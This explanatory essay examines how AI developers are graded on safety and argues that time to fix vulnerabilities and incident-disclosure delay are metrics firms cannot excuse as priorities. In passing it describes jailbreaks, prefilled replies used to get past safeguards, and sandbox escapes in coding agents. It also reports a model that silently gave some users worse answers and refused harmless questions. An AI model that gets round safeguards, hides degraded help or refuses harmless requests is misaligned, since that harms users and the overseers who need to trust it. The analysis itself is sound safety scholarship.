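# Safety Metrics for AI Developers That Firms Cannot Excuse as a Choice of Priorities

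## How are AI developers compared on safety, and where do excuses enter?

An AI safety scorecard grades or ranks AI developers on how well they manage the risks of their systems. Nonprofits and independent researchers have published several since 2024, covering firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each metric, or indicator, in a scorecard measures a single item, such as whether a firm pays outsiders who find flaws in its models, or the median number of days it takes to fix a reported flaw.

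Nobody can measure safety directly, especially safety from disasters that have not happened yet. Every indicator is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for safety. When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop measuring what people wanted it to (Goodhart's law). A firm that wants a better grade will work on whatever earns the grade, which may do little for safety.

A scorecard can also become less effective when no firm is gaming it. A firm with a poor grade can reply that the grade reflects a defensible choice between goals, not a failure. For example, it may say that it released its model for anyone to download because it values open research, or that it took a defence contract because it thinks democracies need the technology. This reply is the tradeoff excuse. It is sometimes a good answer, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the firm made a choice or neglected something.

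A safety metric is hard to excuse if doing badly on it gains a firm nothing that it could defend as a competing goal. The two main candidates are time to fix and disclosure delay. Time to fix is the time between a developer receiving a report of a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its operator meant to prevent) and users getting a working fix. Disclosure delay is the time between a developer learning of an incident and telling victims, regulators or the public.

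Grades matter because other people act on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. They add that a business building on another company's model may inherit operational and legal risks, so a rating can inform what it buys. Regulators can use the same comparisons to look for gaps. The link is fairly direct in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for firms that violate their own.

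### The AI Safety Index

The broadest current scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (the developer of Grok), the French firm Mistral, and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

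The 37 indicators fall into six domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators, Current Harms has nine, Information Sharing has ten, and Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use.

The institute's staff filled in a grading sheet for every indicator, with a definition, a reason for including it and a summary of what each company has done. Most of the evidence is public: research papers, policies, press reports, benchmark scores, and the system cards that developers publish to document a new model. The staff also sent the companies a survey about matters that firms rarely make public, such as whistleblower protections and the terms on which outside testers work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The other four did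 not, and this was the first time xAI had not answered.

Seven outside experts then graded whole domains rather than single indicators, each taking the domains closest to their own field. They graded from A to F against written standards. An F in Risk Assessment, for example, means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which counted most. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

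| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

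No company scored above a C+. Even the highest-scoring companies drew criticism, partly because they had weakened earlier pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, as saying that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark is not a neutral source, but the five completed surveys suggest that some firms care how they are graded.

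Reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and their individual grades stay confidential, so neither readers nor the company itself can work out how much a poor record on incident reporting, for example, lowered a company's grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping the grades consistent.

More seriously, the institute admits that it cannot independently verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Companies also control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The index omits some important things entirely. For example, it does not assess what firms spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish it. The Current Harms domain relies on standard benchmarks, which the institute describes as a floor, and harms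 such as suicides after long chatbot conversations are difficult to count or compare.

For bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, the grading sheet's entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have only "No public bug bounty program identified." Any of these firms might run a private program, as Anthropic does for safety flaws. Outsiders know about Anthropic's because it published a page describing it. A firm with such an entry can say that it does the work but doesn't advertise it. This differs from the tradeoff excuse but has the same effect on the grade.

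Firms can also object to who does the grading. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but it makes it easy for a low-scoring firm to dismiss them as the opinion of a panel of critics. That excuse is far more effective against a letter grade than against a count of days.

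### Why two scorecards can rank the same firms differently

In a narrower study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify and handle catastrophic risks. They ignored nearly everything else a company publishes. Twelve companies had a framework, and the team scored each framework on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

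Each criterion gets a score of 0% (the framework does not mention the matter), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). The team published the score, the reasoning and the relevant quotations for all 780 pairs of company and criterion, which makes this scorecard much easier to check than the index.

The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic leads with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%, while Cohere comes last with 8%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The team concedes that its benchmark is aspirational and that aviation had decades to reach its current standards.

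The measure called the peer ceiling is more useful here. It takes the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and adds these up with the usual weights. The result is 54%, three times the median. A company could reach that score by copying what its competitors have already written down. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%.

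The peer ceiling makes it harder for a firm to claim that a practice is impractical or premature when a competitor has already committed to it. But no single company has shown that it can adopt all the best practices at once, and the scores measure written commitments, which a company may not keep or may keep badly. A firm can also accept that a practice is feasible and still say that it prefers to spend its effort elsewhere, an excuse the peer ceiling does not rebut.

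The study also ranked Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), an odd result compared with the other rankings. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%.

The two scorecards measured different things. Stein-Perlman's site (2025) lists actions that companies can take to improve safety, along with public information about what they are doing. Google DeepMind scored 26% and Meta 0% in his category on planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety proves difficult. Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of each framework and gave no credit for research output or system cards. Meta's wording was more explicit about how a threat might unfold and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed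 necessary". Stelling and colleagues regard the assessments as complementary, which seems right, but a one-point gap on a scale with steps of 25 points in the middle is almost no evidence of which framework is better.

For the Safety Frameworks domain of its index, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They put Google DeepMind (C) slightly above Meta (C-). Both companies had revised their frameworks by then, which may explain some of the difference from SaferAI's ratings, but some of it is probably due to the change of reviewers.

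This means a company can usually find one of the three scorecards that rates it well, and can dispute what went into one that doesn't, even if all three were carefully made. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the rebuilt site, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought them much better than nothing, and that he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% would actually mean. That is a fair question about any composite score, whereas the meaning of a figure such as "41 days from report to fix" is clear.

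### Which indicators invite the excuse

The index's 37 indicators differ in how much room they leave for the tradeoff excuse, and military work leaves the most. According to the grading sheets, OpenAI justifies its military work by citing growing threats from adversaries, Google argues that democracies should lead in AI, and Mistral cites European autonomy. Anthropic also defends its national-security work, but refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. One can reject all of these arguments, but national defence is a real goal and reasonable people disagree about it. The grading was also uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although all the Western companies on the list now pursue such contracts.

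The index counts openness both for and against a company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run them. This counts against them on the indicator for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), because a malicious user can train the safeguards away. It also counts in their favour on user privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone.

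In its defence, Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on the concentration of power in a few companies. This is hard to dismiss as a reply to the fine-tuning indicator. It is weaker as a reply to an F, because the institute also found no published safety framework or public bug bounty at Mistral, and openness doesn't explain why these are missing.

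Companies can defend their policy positions in the same way. OpenAI opposed a 2024 California safety bill, arguing that it would hinder innovation, and a trade group that represents Google argued that the disclosure rules in SB 53 could expose trade secrets or magnify security weaknesses. These arguments could be correct, and a person who cares about safety might hold them, even though they also suit the companies. Indicators that count voluntary pledges raise a related problem for Chinese firms, which can answer that binding national rules serve the same purpose as pledges elsewhere. For this reason, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain.

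The index also credits companies for publishing safety research, but one reviewer thought it was a mistake to rely on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because "detection is not prevention." A company that has focused on interpretability can correctly respond that experts disagree about which research will succeed, as the reviewer's remark shows.

It is much harder to think of a rival goal that a firm serves by leaving a vulnerability report unanswered. In one example from the grading sheets, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million records that included users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers resorted to mass emails and guessed LinkedIn profiles. Someone locked the database within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied to them. Having no security contact gave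 DeepSeek no benefit that it could defend in public, whatever one thinks about open models or Chinese regulation.

Failing to disclose incidents is nearly as hard to excuse. A firm that conceals an incident avoids embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, but it can hardly call avoiding them a competing value. Investigations take time and early details can help attackers, which can justify a delay of days or weeks but not silence. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. It does regularly publish reports on misuse it has disrupted, so the lack of such a policy looks more like an omission than a principled choice.

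The index collects little data for comparing firms on speed, however. Its bug bounty indicator covers companies' response processes, but the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI give no timeline for investigating and resolving a report. Google promises to fix bugs "in a sensible timeframe". Only xAI, which ranks seventh of nine overall, has figures. It usually triages a report within about a day and resolves it within about three weeks. But xAI's scheme excludes model behaviour and AI safety issues, so those figures describe ordinary security bugs. For incidents, the grading sheet lists commitments and published misuse reports, but not how many days firms take to tell anyone about an incident after learning of it.

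These matters also count for little in the final grade. Three of the 37 indicators cover them: bug bounties, major incidents and the response to them, and incident reporting. If reviewers had weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the three together would have made up about 6% of a company's overall score.

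## When is a weak score a failure and not a choice of priorities?

A firm might defend a weak score by saying, for example, that it accepted weaker safeguards to keep its model useful. This implies that stronger safeguards would have made the model less useful. Sometimes that is false, and then the firm's priorities don't explain its score.

### Dominated choices and the Pareto frontier

An option is a dominated choice if an available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The options that are not dominated make up the Pareto frontier. A firm on the frontier can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another, but a firm below it could improve on at least one goal without doing worse on any other.

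Anthropic's classifiers, filters that guard a model against jailbreaks (inputs that get it past its safeguards), come close to a real example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version was about as robust on synthetic tests, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%, and had moderate running costs. Once the updated version existed, a firm could hardly defend using the prototype by saying that it cared more about robustness, because the prototype offered little or no extra robustness. The two results come from different kinds of test, so the prototype may have held up slightly better against skilled people.

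A firm can excuse a weak score as a tradeoff only if it is on the frontier, where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. Suppose that a firm's priorities are a set of weights, one for each goal and all above zero. If option Y does at least as well as option X on every goal and better on one, then Y has the higher weighted total whatever the weights are, so no set of priorities makes X the best choice. A firm that chose X either made a mistake or cared about some goal that it hasn't mentioned.

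But being on the frontier doesn't make a firm's choice a good one. A firm that spends nothing on safety and earns the highest profits in the industry is also on the frontier, since any spending on safety would reduce its profits. Its excuse is coherent, but the public can still reject its priorities.

The frontier also moves as methods improve. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a successor to the 2025 design. The new version costs much less to run, refuses fewer harmless requests and fixes weaknesses in the first. A developer that had a good excuse for a weak score in 2025 has a worse one now if it still uses the 2025 design.

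A company can call a decision a tradeoff without showing that there was one. In June 2026, users learned that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help developing frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." There may well have been a tradeoff, since hiding a safeguard gives people who want to evade it less information. But Anthropic didn't say in its apology how much protection the secrecy added. If it added none, Anthropic chose an option below the frontier, which is a different mistake from striking the wrong balance.

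### Conditions for a hard-to-excuse metric

Strict dominance is rare because nearly every improvement requires some sacrifice, even if it is only the staff time needed to answer vulnerability reports. A practical test therefore has to allow for small sacrifices and compare them with the safety gained. Suppose a firm takes 60 days to fix a typical flaw and could cut this to 10 days by spending an extra 0.1% of its engineering budget. To defend the 60 days, it would have to argue that a thousandth of its budget matters more than 50 extra days in which attackers can use the flaw. A firm could argue this, but it would be embarrassing to defend to customers.

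A poor score is hard to excuse when it nearly always reflects a choice like this one. Five conditions together make that likely:

- Every firm professes the goal that the metric stands for.
- More is better over the range in which firms actually score.
- Improving costs little beside the firm's means.
- At least one comparable developer already does it.
- The result is within the firm's control.

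These requirements follow from the definition of a dominated choice. The alternative has to be better on a goal that the firm accepts, so everyone must profess the goal and more of it must be better. The alternative can't be much worse on the firm's other goals, so it has to take few resources. The firm also has to be able to choose it. A competitor's example shows that it can be done, and control over the result means that this firm can do it too.

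Part of this idea appeared earlier in *Race to the Top*, an essay on benchmarks for AI safety. The essay argued that benchmarks would help people track progress, give researchers professional incentives to work on safety, and support audits and regulation. It also suggested promoting the idea of a race to the top on safety, but it didn't separate results that a developer could explain away from those it couldn't.

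Each condition rules out metrics that might otherwise look suitable.

**Professed goals.** One possible metric is how reliably a model refuses to help people build competing frontier models. Anthropic tried to make Fable 5 do this, so other developers have a peer to be compared with, and the result is largely up to the developer. But according to Fortune, the critics of Anthropic's safeguards included open-source researchers who object to its closed policies, and a developer with their outlook would be proud of a low score. By contrast, no developer says in public that it is content to leave users exposed to known flaws. Even a firm that secretly doesn't care about fixing them can't use its indifference as an excuse.

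**More is better.** All the leading developers say they want to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons, so a scorecard could count how many biology requests a model turns away. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* shows the problem with this. When its author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filters switched the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic soon fixed that case, but a count of blocked requests would have raised the company's score for the mistake. A good scorecard would also count the harmless requests that a model refuses. But blocking dangerous requests and answering harmless ones are conflicting goals, so a firm with a weak score on one can say it prioritized the other.

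Disclosure delay has a milder version of this problem. Cutting the delay from six months to two weeks is almost certainly an improvement, but cutting it from two days to two hours may not be. A weak score is therefore hard to excuse as a choice of priorities only when the delay is long.

A company can more easily excuse a weak score as a choice of priorities when improving it would require a large sacrifice. Around the start of 2025, Evan Hubinger, who works on testing Anthropic's approach to alignment, asked readers of the forum LessWrong what the company should do differently. The answers, in *evhub's Shortform*, are a useful source of candidate metrics. One commenter wanted Anthropic to spend more than 10% of its capital on safety and governance work. Every developer says it cares about safety, and more spending is probably better, but that is a lot of money with many competing uses. Another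 commenter guessed that getting the total existential risk below about 0.25% would probably mean "effectively shutting down". A company can reasonably call its decision not to do so a tradeoff, even if one thinks it should shut down.

The condition refers to the firm's means because the same cost is harder for some firms to bear than for others. Keeping engineers on call overnight to deal with reported flaws is trivial for Google but might be a burden for a company with fifty employees. A scorecard could allow for this by comparing firms of similar size or by setting a threshold low enough for the smallest firm to meet.

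**A peer already does it.** A commenter in the thread also suggested that Anthropic record everything that happens inside the company and commit to publishing it after ten years. Storage is cheap and developers all say they value transparency, but the commenter labelled the idea "untested", which is a good enough excuse not to do it. Staff might stop writing down their doubts, or the recordings might expose customers' secrets. These objections become much weaker once a competitor has tried the practice without serious harm. This is why the peer floor, a minimum standard, includes only protections that competing developers already use.

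I like this condition least because it lets developers excuse failings that the whole industry shares. If no developer discloses incidents quickly, each can say that nobody has shown it to be practical. For simple practices, an example from another industry might be enough to show that. Software companies have long published security contacts, so an AI developer without one can't claim the idea is new. DeepSeek had none when researchers found its exposed database.

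**Control.** The number of harmful AI systems that people build with a developer's help is close to what matters. But as another comment in the thread points out, if nine out of ten providers block such customers, the customers go to the tenth and the harmful systems still get built. The nine can't prevent it. Counts of attempted attacks have a similar flaw because a popular model attracts more attackers. Time to fix is better in this respect, since the developer receives the report and decides who works on it. This measure is less clear-cut for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it can release a repaired version but can't repair copies already downloaded.

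On paper, time to fix meets all five conditions fairly well for developers that run their own models, but only when a published peer figure exists, and few do. A metric can also meet all five conditions and still be weak evidence of safety. One example is how fast a developer replies to emails about its safety policy.

### Scoring each firm with the weights that flatter it most

A scorecard usually combines several metrics, so a firm can accept every metric and still object to how much each one counts. The AI Safety Index is open to this objection because its reviewers choose their own weights within each domain.

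Governments raise the same complaint about international rankings, and economists have developed a reply. In *'Benefit of the doubt' composite indicators*, Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008) describe a method that scores each country using the weights that favour it most. The method borrows from data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing the efficiency of organisations. According to *Tricks with the BoD model* (2020), it is one of four statistical models that the OECD recommended in 2008 for building composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number. Researchers have applied it to indices including the Human Development Index, the OECD's Better Life Index and the Environmental Performance Index.

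The method works just as well for firms. The formula in Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019) divides a firm's weighted total by the best total that any firm gets with the same weights. The method then searches for the weights that make this ratio as large as possible. A firm scores 1 if some set of weights puts it first or tied for first, and less than 1 if it trails another firm under every set.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the ratio, so one can fix the best total at 1. This turns the search into a linear programme, a standard type of problem that a computer solves almost instantly. With two indicators, let y₁ and y₂ be the scores of the firm under assessment:

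- Choose weights w₁ and w₂ to maximise w₁y₁ + w₂y₂.
- For every firm in the comparison, with scores x₁ and x₂, keep w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ at or below 1.
- Keep both weights at or above zero.

More indicators make the sums longer but change nothing else.

Take three invented firms with points out of ten for how fast they fix flaws and how fast they disclose incidents.

| Firm | Fixing flaws | Disclosing incidents | Most flattering weights | Score |
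|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 1/8 and 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0 and 1/8 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1/12 and 1/12 | 5/6 |

A scores 1 by putting all the weight on fixing flaws, and B does the same with disclosure. For C, the method maximises 5w₁ + 5w₂ while keeping A's total, 8w₁ + 4w₂, and B's total, 4w₁ + 8w₂, at or below 1. Adding the two limits gives 12w₁ + 12w₂ ≤ 2, so w₁ + w₂ is at most 1/6 and C's total is at most 5/6. C reaches 5/6 when both weights are 1/12.

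We can also see this without weights. An equal mix of A and B scores 6 points on each indicator, while C scores 5 on both, or 5/6 as much.

So C can't blame its weak score on the choice of weights, because at least one rival scores higher whatever weights it proposes. C beats A only if fixing flaws gets less than a quarter of the total weight, and B beats C whenever fixing flaws gets less than three quarters.

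In the index, Anthropic got higher grades than Google DeepMind for both safety frameworks and existential safety, so no weighting of those two domains would put Google DeepMind level with Anthropic. Google DeepMind can dispute the grades.

#### What the method leaves open

In the worked example, neither A nor B dominates C, because A is worse than C at disclosure and B is worse than C at fixing flaws. Only the mix of A and B dominates C, but no firm has the scores of that mix, and it might not be possible to create one. Perhaps A fixes flaws quickly because its security engineers don't write up incidents, and a firm that tried to do some of each would end up with C's scores. I doubt this for fixing and disclosure, which can have separate staff, but it could easily be true for goals that compete for the same people or computing power.

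C could also say that it values balance. Judging each firm by its weaker indicator puts C first, with 5 to the others' 4. No weighted average can express this preference. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge partly account for it by using a weighted geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them and penalises uneven performance. With equal weights, A and B then have about 5.7 and C still has 5. This raises C's relative score to about 0.88, which is still behind A and B.

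A score of 1 is easy to get, even for a dominated firm. Suppose we add a fourth firm, D, with 1 point for fixing flaws and 8 for disclosure. If all the weight goes on disclosure, D ties with B and scores 1, even though B equals it on disclosure and is far better at fixing flaws. The usual remedy is to set a minimum weight for each indicator. If each must get at least a quarter of the total, D falls to about 0.89 and the other three scores don't change. But someone has to choose the minimum, which brings back some of the argument about weights. *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* takes a related approach, testing whether one unit stays ahead of another across a whole set of reasonable weights.

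The problem gets worse with many indicators and few firms, as in AI. Any firm that comes first on a single indicator can get a perfect score of 1 by putting all its weight there. xAI got an F in the index, but it could get a perfect score this way because it is the only one of the nine companies with published response times for bug reports. The method is therefore much more useful for a handful of hard-to-excuse metrics than for all 37 of the index's indicators.

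The method settles disputes about how to weight indicators, but not about which indicators to include. In the basic version, a firm can remove an indicator it dislikes by giving it a weight of zero, but it can't add one that the scorecard's makers left out. Suppose they had measured how well each firm protects whistleblowers, and C had 9 points while A and B had 1 each. C would then score 1. A firm such as Mistral, which thinks that scorecards undervalue open models, could accept the mathematics and still ask the makers to add an indicator.

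### The dispute over prefilled replies

One suggestion for Anthropic in Hubinger's thread led to an argument about whether the company was making a dominated choice. The suggestion concerned prefilling, a feature of Anthropic's API (the interface through which software developers use its models). Prefilling let a customer write the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the feature for skipping introductions, enforcing output formats and keeping characters consistent in role-play. Prefilling also gave people a way around the model's safeguards.

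Ted Sanders of OpenAI proposed that Anthropic disable prefilling. He wrote that OpenAI had done so for safety, "despite knowing that customers love the better steerability it offers," and that no model resisted this kind of jailbreak perfectly. He thought that if all the major providers removed the feature, it might stay off, but that the longer some of them kept it, the more likely everyone was to give up on removing it. Abhinav Pola, another commenter, called removal "low-hanging fruit".

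The proposal looked strong by the five conditions. A large competitor had already removed the feature, Anthropic could do so without anyone's help, and it said it cared about jailbreaks. Sanders conceded that prefilling might add little to the harm other jailbreaks could already do. On balance, readers voted against the proposal.

Sanders had suggested that Anthropic was passing up an easy gain by not removing the feature. One commenter voted against this, saying that removal wasn't "on the cost-robustness pareto frontier", meaning that other measures would give more protection for the same cost. The commenter also doubted that AI companies should put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of other concerns, except as practice for later problems, but accepted that they would probably need such resistance once models could give more help with biological weapons.

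Another reply gave Anthropic's side: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill." It came after Anthropic announced the classifiers in early February 2025 and before the middle of March. If the classifiers already stopped the attacks, removing prefill would have annoyed customers for no gain. Pola wasn't convinced, and doubted that Anthropic's public test of the classifiers had drawn a representative sample of the attacks people use in practice.

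Nobody in the exchange quantified how much protection removing prefilling would add to the classifiers, or how much customers would lose. Pola did run a small experiment on an older Claude model, but it mostly concerned a related practice that removing prefilling would not have prevented. The losses were real, though, and affected several groups. According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, developers find it harder to get reliable output when providers withhold tools such as prefilling. Safety researchers use it too, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that studies of alignment and jailbreaking often rely on it.

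On this evidence, I think Anthropic's excuse was decent in early 2025, but it depended heavily on the company's own confidence in its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later reported weaknesses in the first version, though this doesn't show that prefilling was one of them.

Anthropic has since removed prefilling from its newer models. Its *Prompting best practices* says that models from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards reject requests that prefill the final reply. The first of these, Claude Opus 4.6, came out about a year after the exchange, and its *System Card* (2026) is from February 2026. Earlier models still accept prefilled replies but are being phased out. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. They also warn that prefilling that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 can cause an error on its October 2026 successor, Haiku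 5.5.

This doesn't prove that Sanders was right about safety. Anthropic's stated reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. The same guide directs customers to other features for controlling a reply's format. It also says some customers had used prefilling to get past unnecessary refusals, which newer models make less often. Anthropic may have had safety reasons as well, but the guide doesn't mention any.

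Whatever the motive, a competitor that still offers prefilling on a closed model would need a better excuse than Anthropic needed in early 2025, when a developer could say that its customers needed the feature. OpenAI and Anthropic now both withhold it from their newest models, and Anthropic says that most customers can do without it. A developer that publishes its weights is in a different position because anyone who runs the model can prefill its replies, and the developer cannot prevent this.

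## How is time to fix measured for ordinary software?

Security researchers have timed software companies' repairs for years, and some of them publish the date they reported each flaw. Their methods also work for much of what AI developers ship. Coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run on customers' computers and have the same kinds of bugs as a browser or a phone, though flaws in the models themselves are harder to time.

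### Releasing a fix and installing it

People use "time to patch" both for the time a vendor takes to release a fix and for the time its customers take to install it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI is changing vulnerability research, cites evidence that installing a patch on 90% of the machines in large organisations can take more than six months. It also cites Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

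A scorecard of developers should use the release time, because the developer controls it, though the developer also has some influence over when users install the fix. According to research that Lbath and colleagues cite, half of a group of vulnerable machines were patched within 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones. Anthropic updates Claude Code automatically for many users. Those users got the fix for one flaw without doing anything, while people who update by hand had to install it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026). When software runs on the developer's own servers, a release reaches everyone at once.

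A fix can also be delayed in passing from one company to another. Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other firms' software, calls this the upstream patch gap. For instance, a chip maker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use it have not yet added the repair to their own updates. Phone users are still exposed, so a phone maker's time to fix should not be counted as ending on the date of the chip maker's repair.

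### The steps of the clock

A report normally goes through seven steps, though not always in this order.

| Step | What happens | Effect of starting or stopping the clock here |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone tells the firm about the flaw | The fairest start, since the firm can act from then on |
| Acknowledgement | The firm replies | Starting here rewards slow replies, and stopping here measures only replies |
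| Triage | The firm reproduces the flaw and rates its severity | Starting here leaves out the time a report spends in the queue |
| Interim mitigation | The firm blocks the known attack or switches off a feature | Stopping here credits quick protection, but the flaw remains |
| Fix | The firm releases a corrected version | The fairest end, provided that the fix works |
| Verification | Someone checks that the flaw is gone | Stopping here adds testing time but catches failed fixes |
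| Publication | The firm or the researcher describes the flaw in public | Stopping here adds any time they chose to wait |

A flaw in OpenAI's Codex shows how much the measured time depends on where the clock stops. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme at the security company TrendAI, acquires flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Its *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) gives dates for a bug that let malicious code escape the sandbox, the barrier between such code and the rest of the computer. OpenAI acknowledged the report after one day and reproduced the flaw after 41 days. A week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted no bounty and asked when a fix would come, and OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The Zero Day Initiative published the flaw on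 day 63, with no fix to recommend. OpenAI's time is one day if the clock stops at acknowledgement, 41 days if it stops at reproduction and more than 63 days if it stops at a fix.

Even the start of the clock can be unclear when a firm is hard to reach. Under the Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, staff who get no answer within five business days try again, and after five more they may look for an intermediary. If the clock started only when the right person opened the report, a firm could keep it from starting by having no security contact. It is better to start the clock at the first serious attempt to reach the firm.

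Duplicate reports can also distort time to fix, because the developer may have found the flaw before the report arrived. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a way past Claude Code's network filter that the researcher Aonan Guan reported on 3 April 2026 and Anthropic closed as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had already found the flaw, published a fix to the underlying code library on 27 March and shipped it in Claude Code on 31 March. (Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version.) Counting from Guan's report, Anthropic's time to fix is minus three days. The actual time runs from when its team found the flaw, but Anthropic did not give that date. By Guan's account, the flaw had been in the product since 20 October 2025, 162 days before the release that Anthropic cites.

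A duplicate should therefore inherit the date of the earliest report, and a scorecard should separately list flaws that a firm found itself. In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, for example, Anthropic warned that it would probably close some reports about Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates because it was already working on a broader repair. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge reports within three business days but set no deadline for a fix.

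Outsiders can check when a vendor was told of a flaw only if someone publishes the date. Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it, naming the vendor, the product, the date and the deadline. Willis says this will make it easier to track how long after the first report a fix reaches users' devices. He says the announcements don't help attackers, because Project Zero withholds the technical details, but concedes that they may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn. The announcements don't include a severity rating, so readers can't tell whether a slow vendor is leaving a dangerous flaw unfixed or a trivial one.

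The end of the clock can change a ranking. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, looked at bugs in three browser projects with public code, where anyone can see when developers add a repair and when they release it to users. The averages, in days from the report, were:

| Browser | Bugs | To public repair | To release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 29.9 |
| WebKit (Apple) | 27 | 11.6 | 72.7 |
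| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 37.8 |

WebKit's time to fix is five days shorter than Firefox's when measured to the repair, but five weeks longer when measured to the release. The release is the better endpoint because attackers can study a public repair before users have it, and Firefox's developers hold repairs back for this reason. The risk has grown since Schoen wrote. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, wrote working attacks on browser engines within hours, using only public patches.

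If a fix fails, time to fix should still be measured from the original report until the flaw is actually repaired. Otherwise a firm could report a 100-day repair as a 10-day repair followed by a second, apparently new flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left part of the vulnerability in place.

The date a vulnerability was made public is the easiest to find, but it is often the wrong one for measuring time to fix. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives a report date of 2 June and a publication date of 10 September, 100 days later. It confirms that OpenAI had fixed the flaw by publication but doesn't give the date of the fix, so OpenAI may have needed far less than 100 days.

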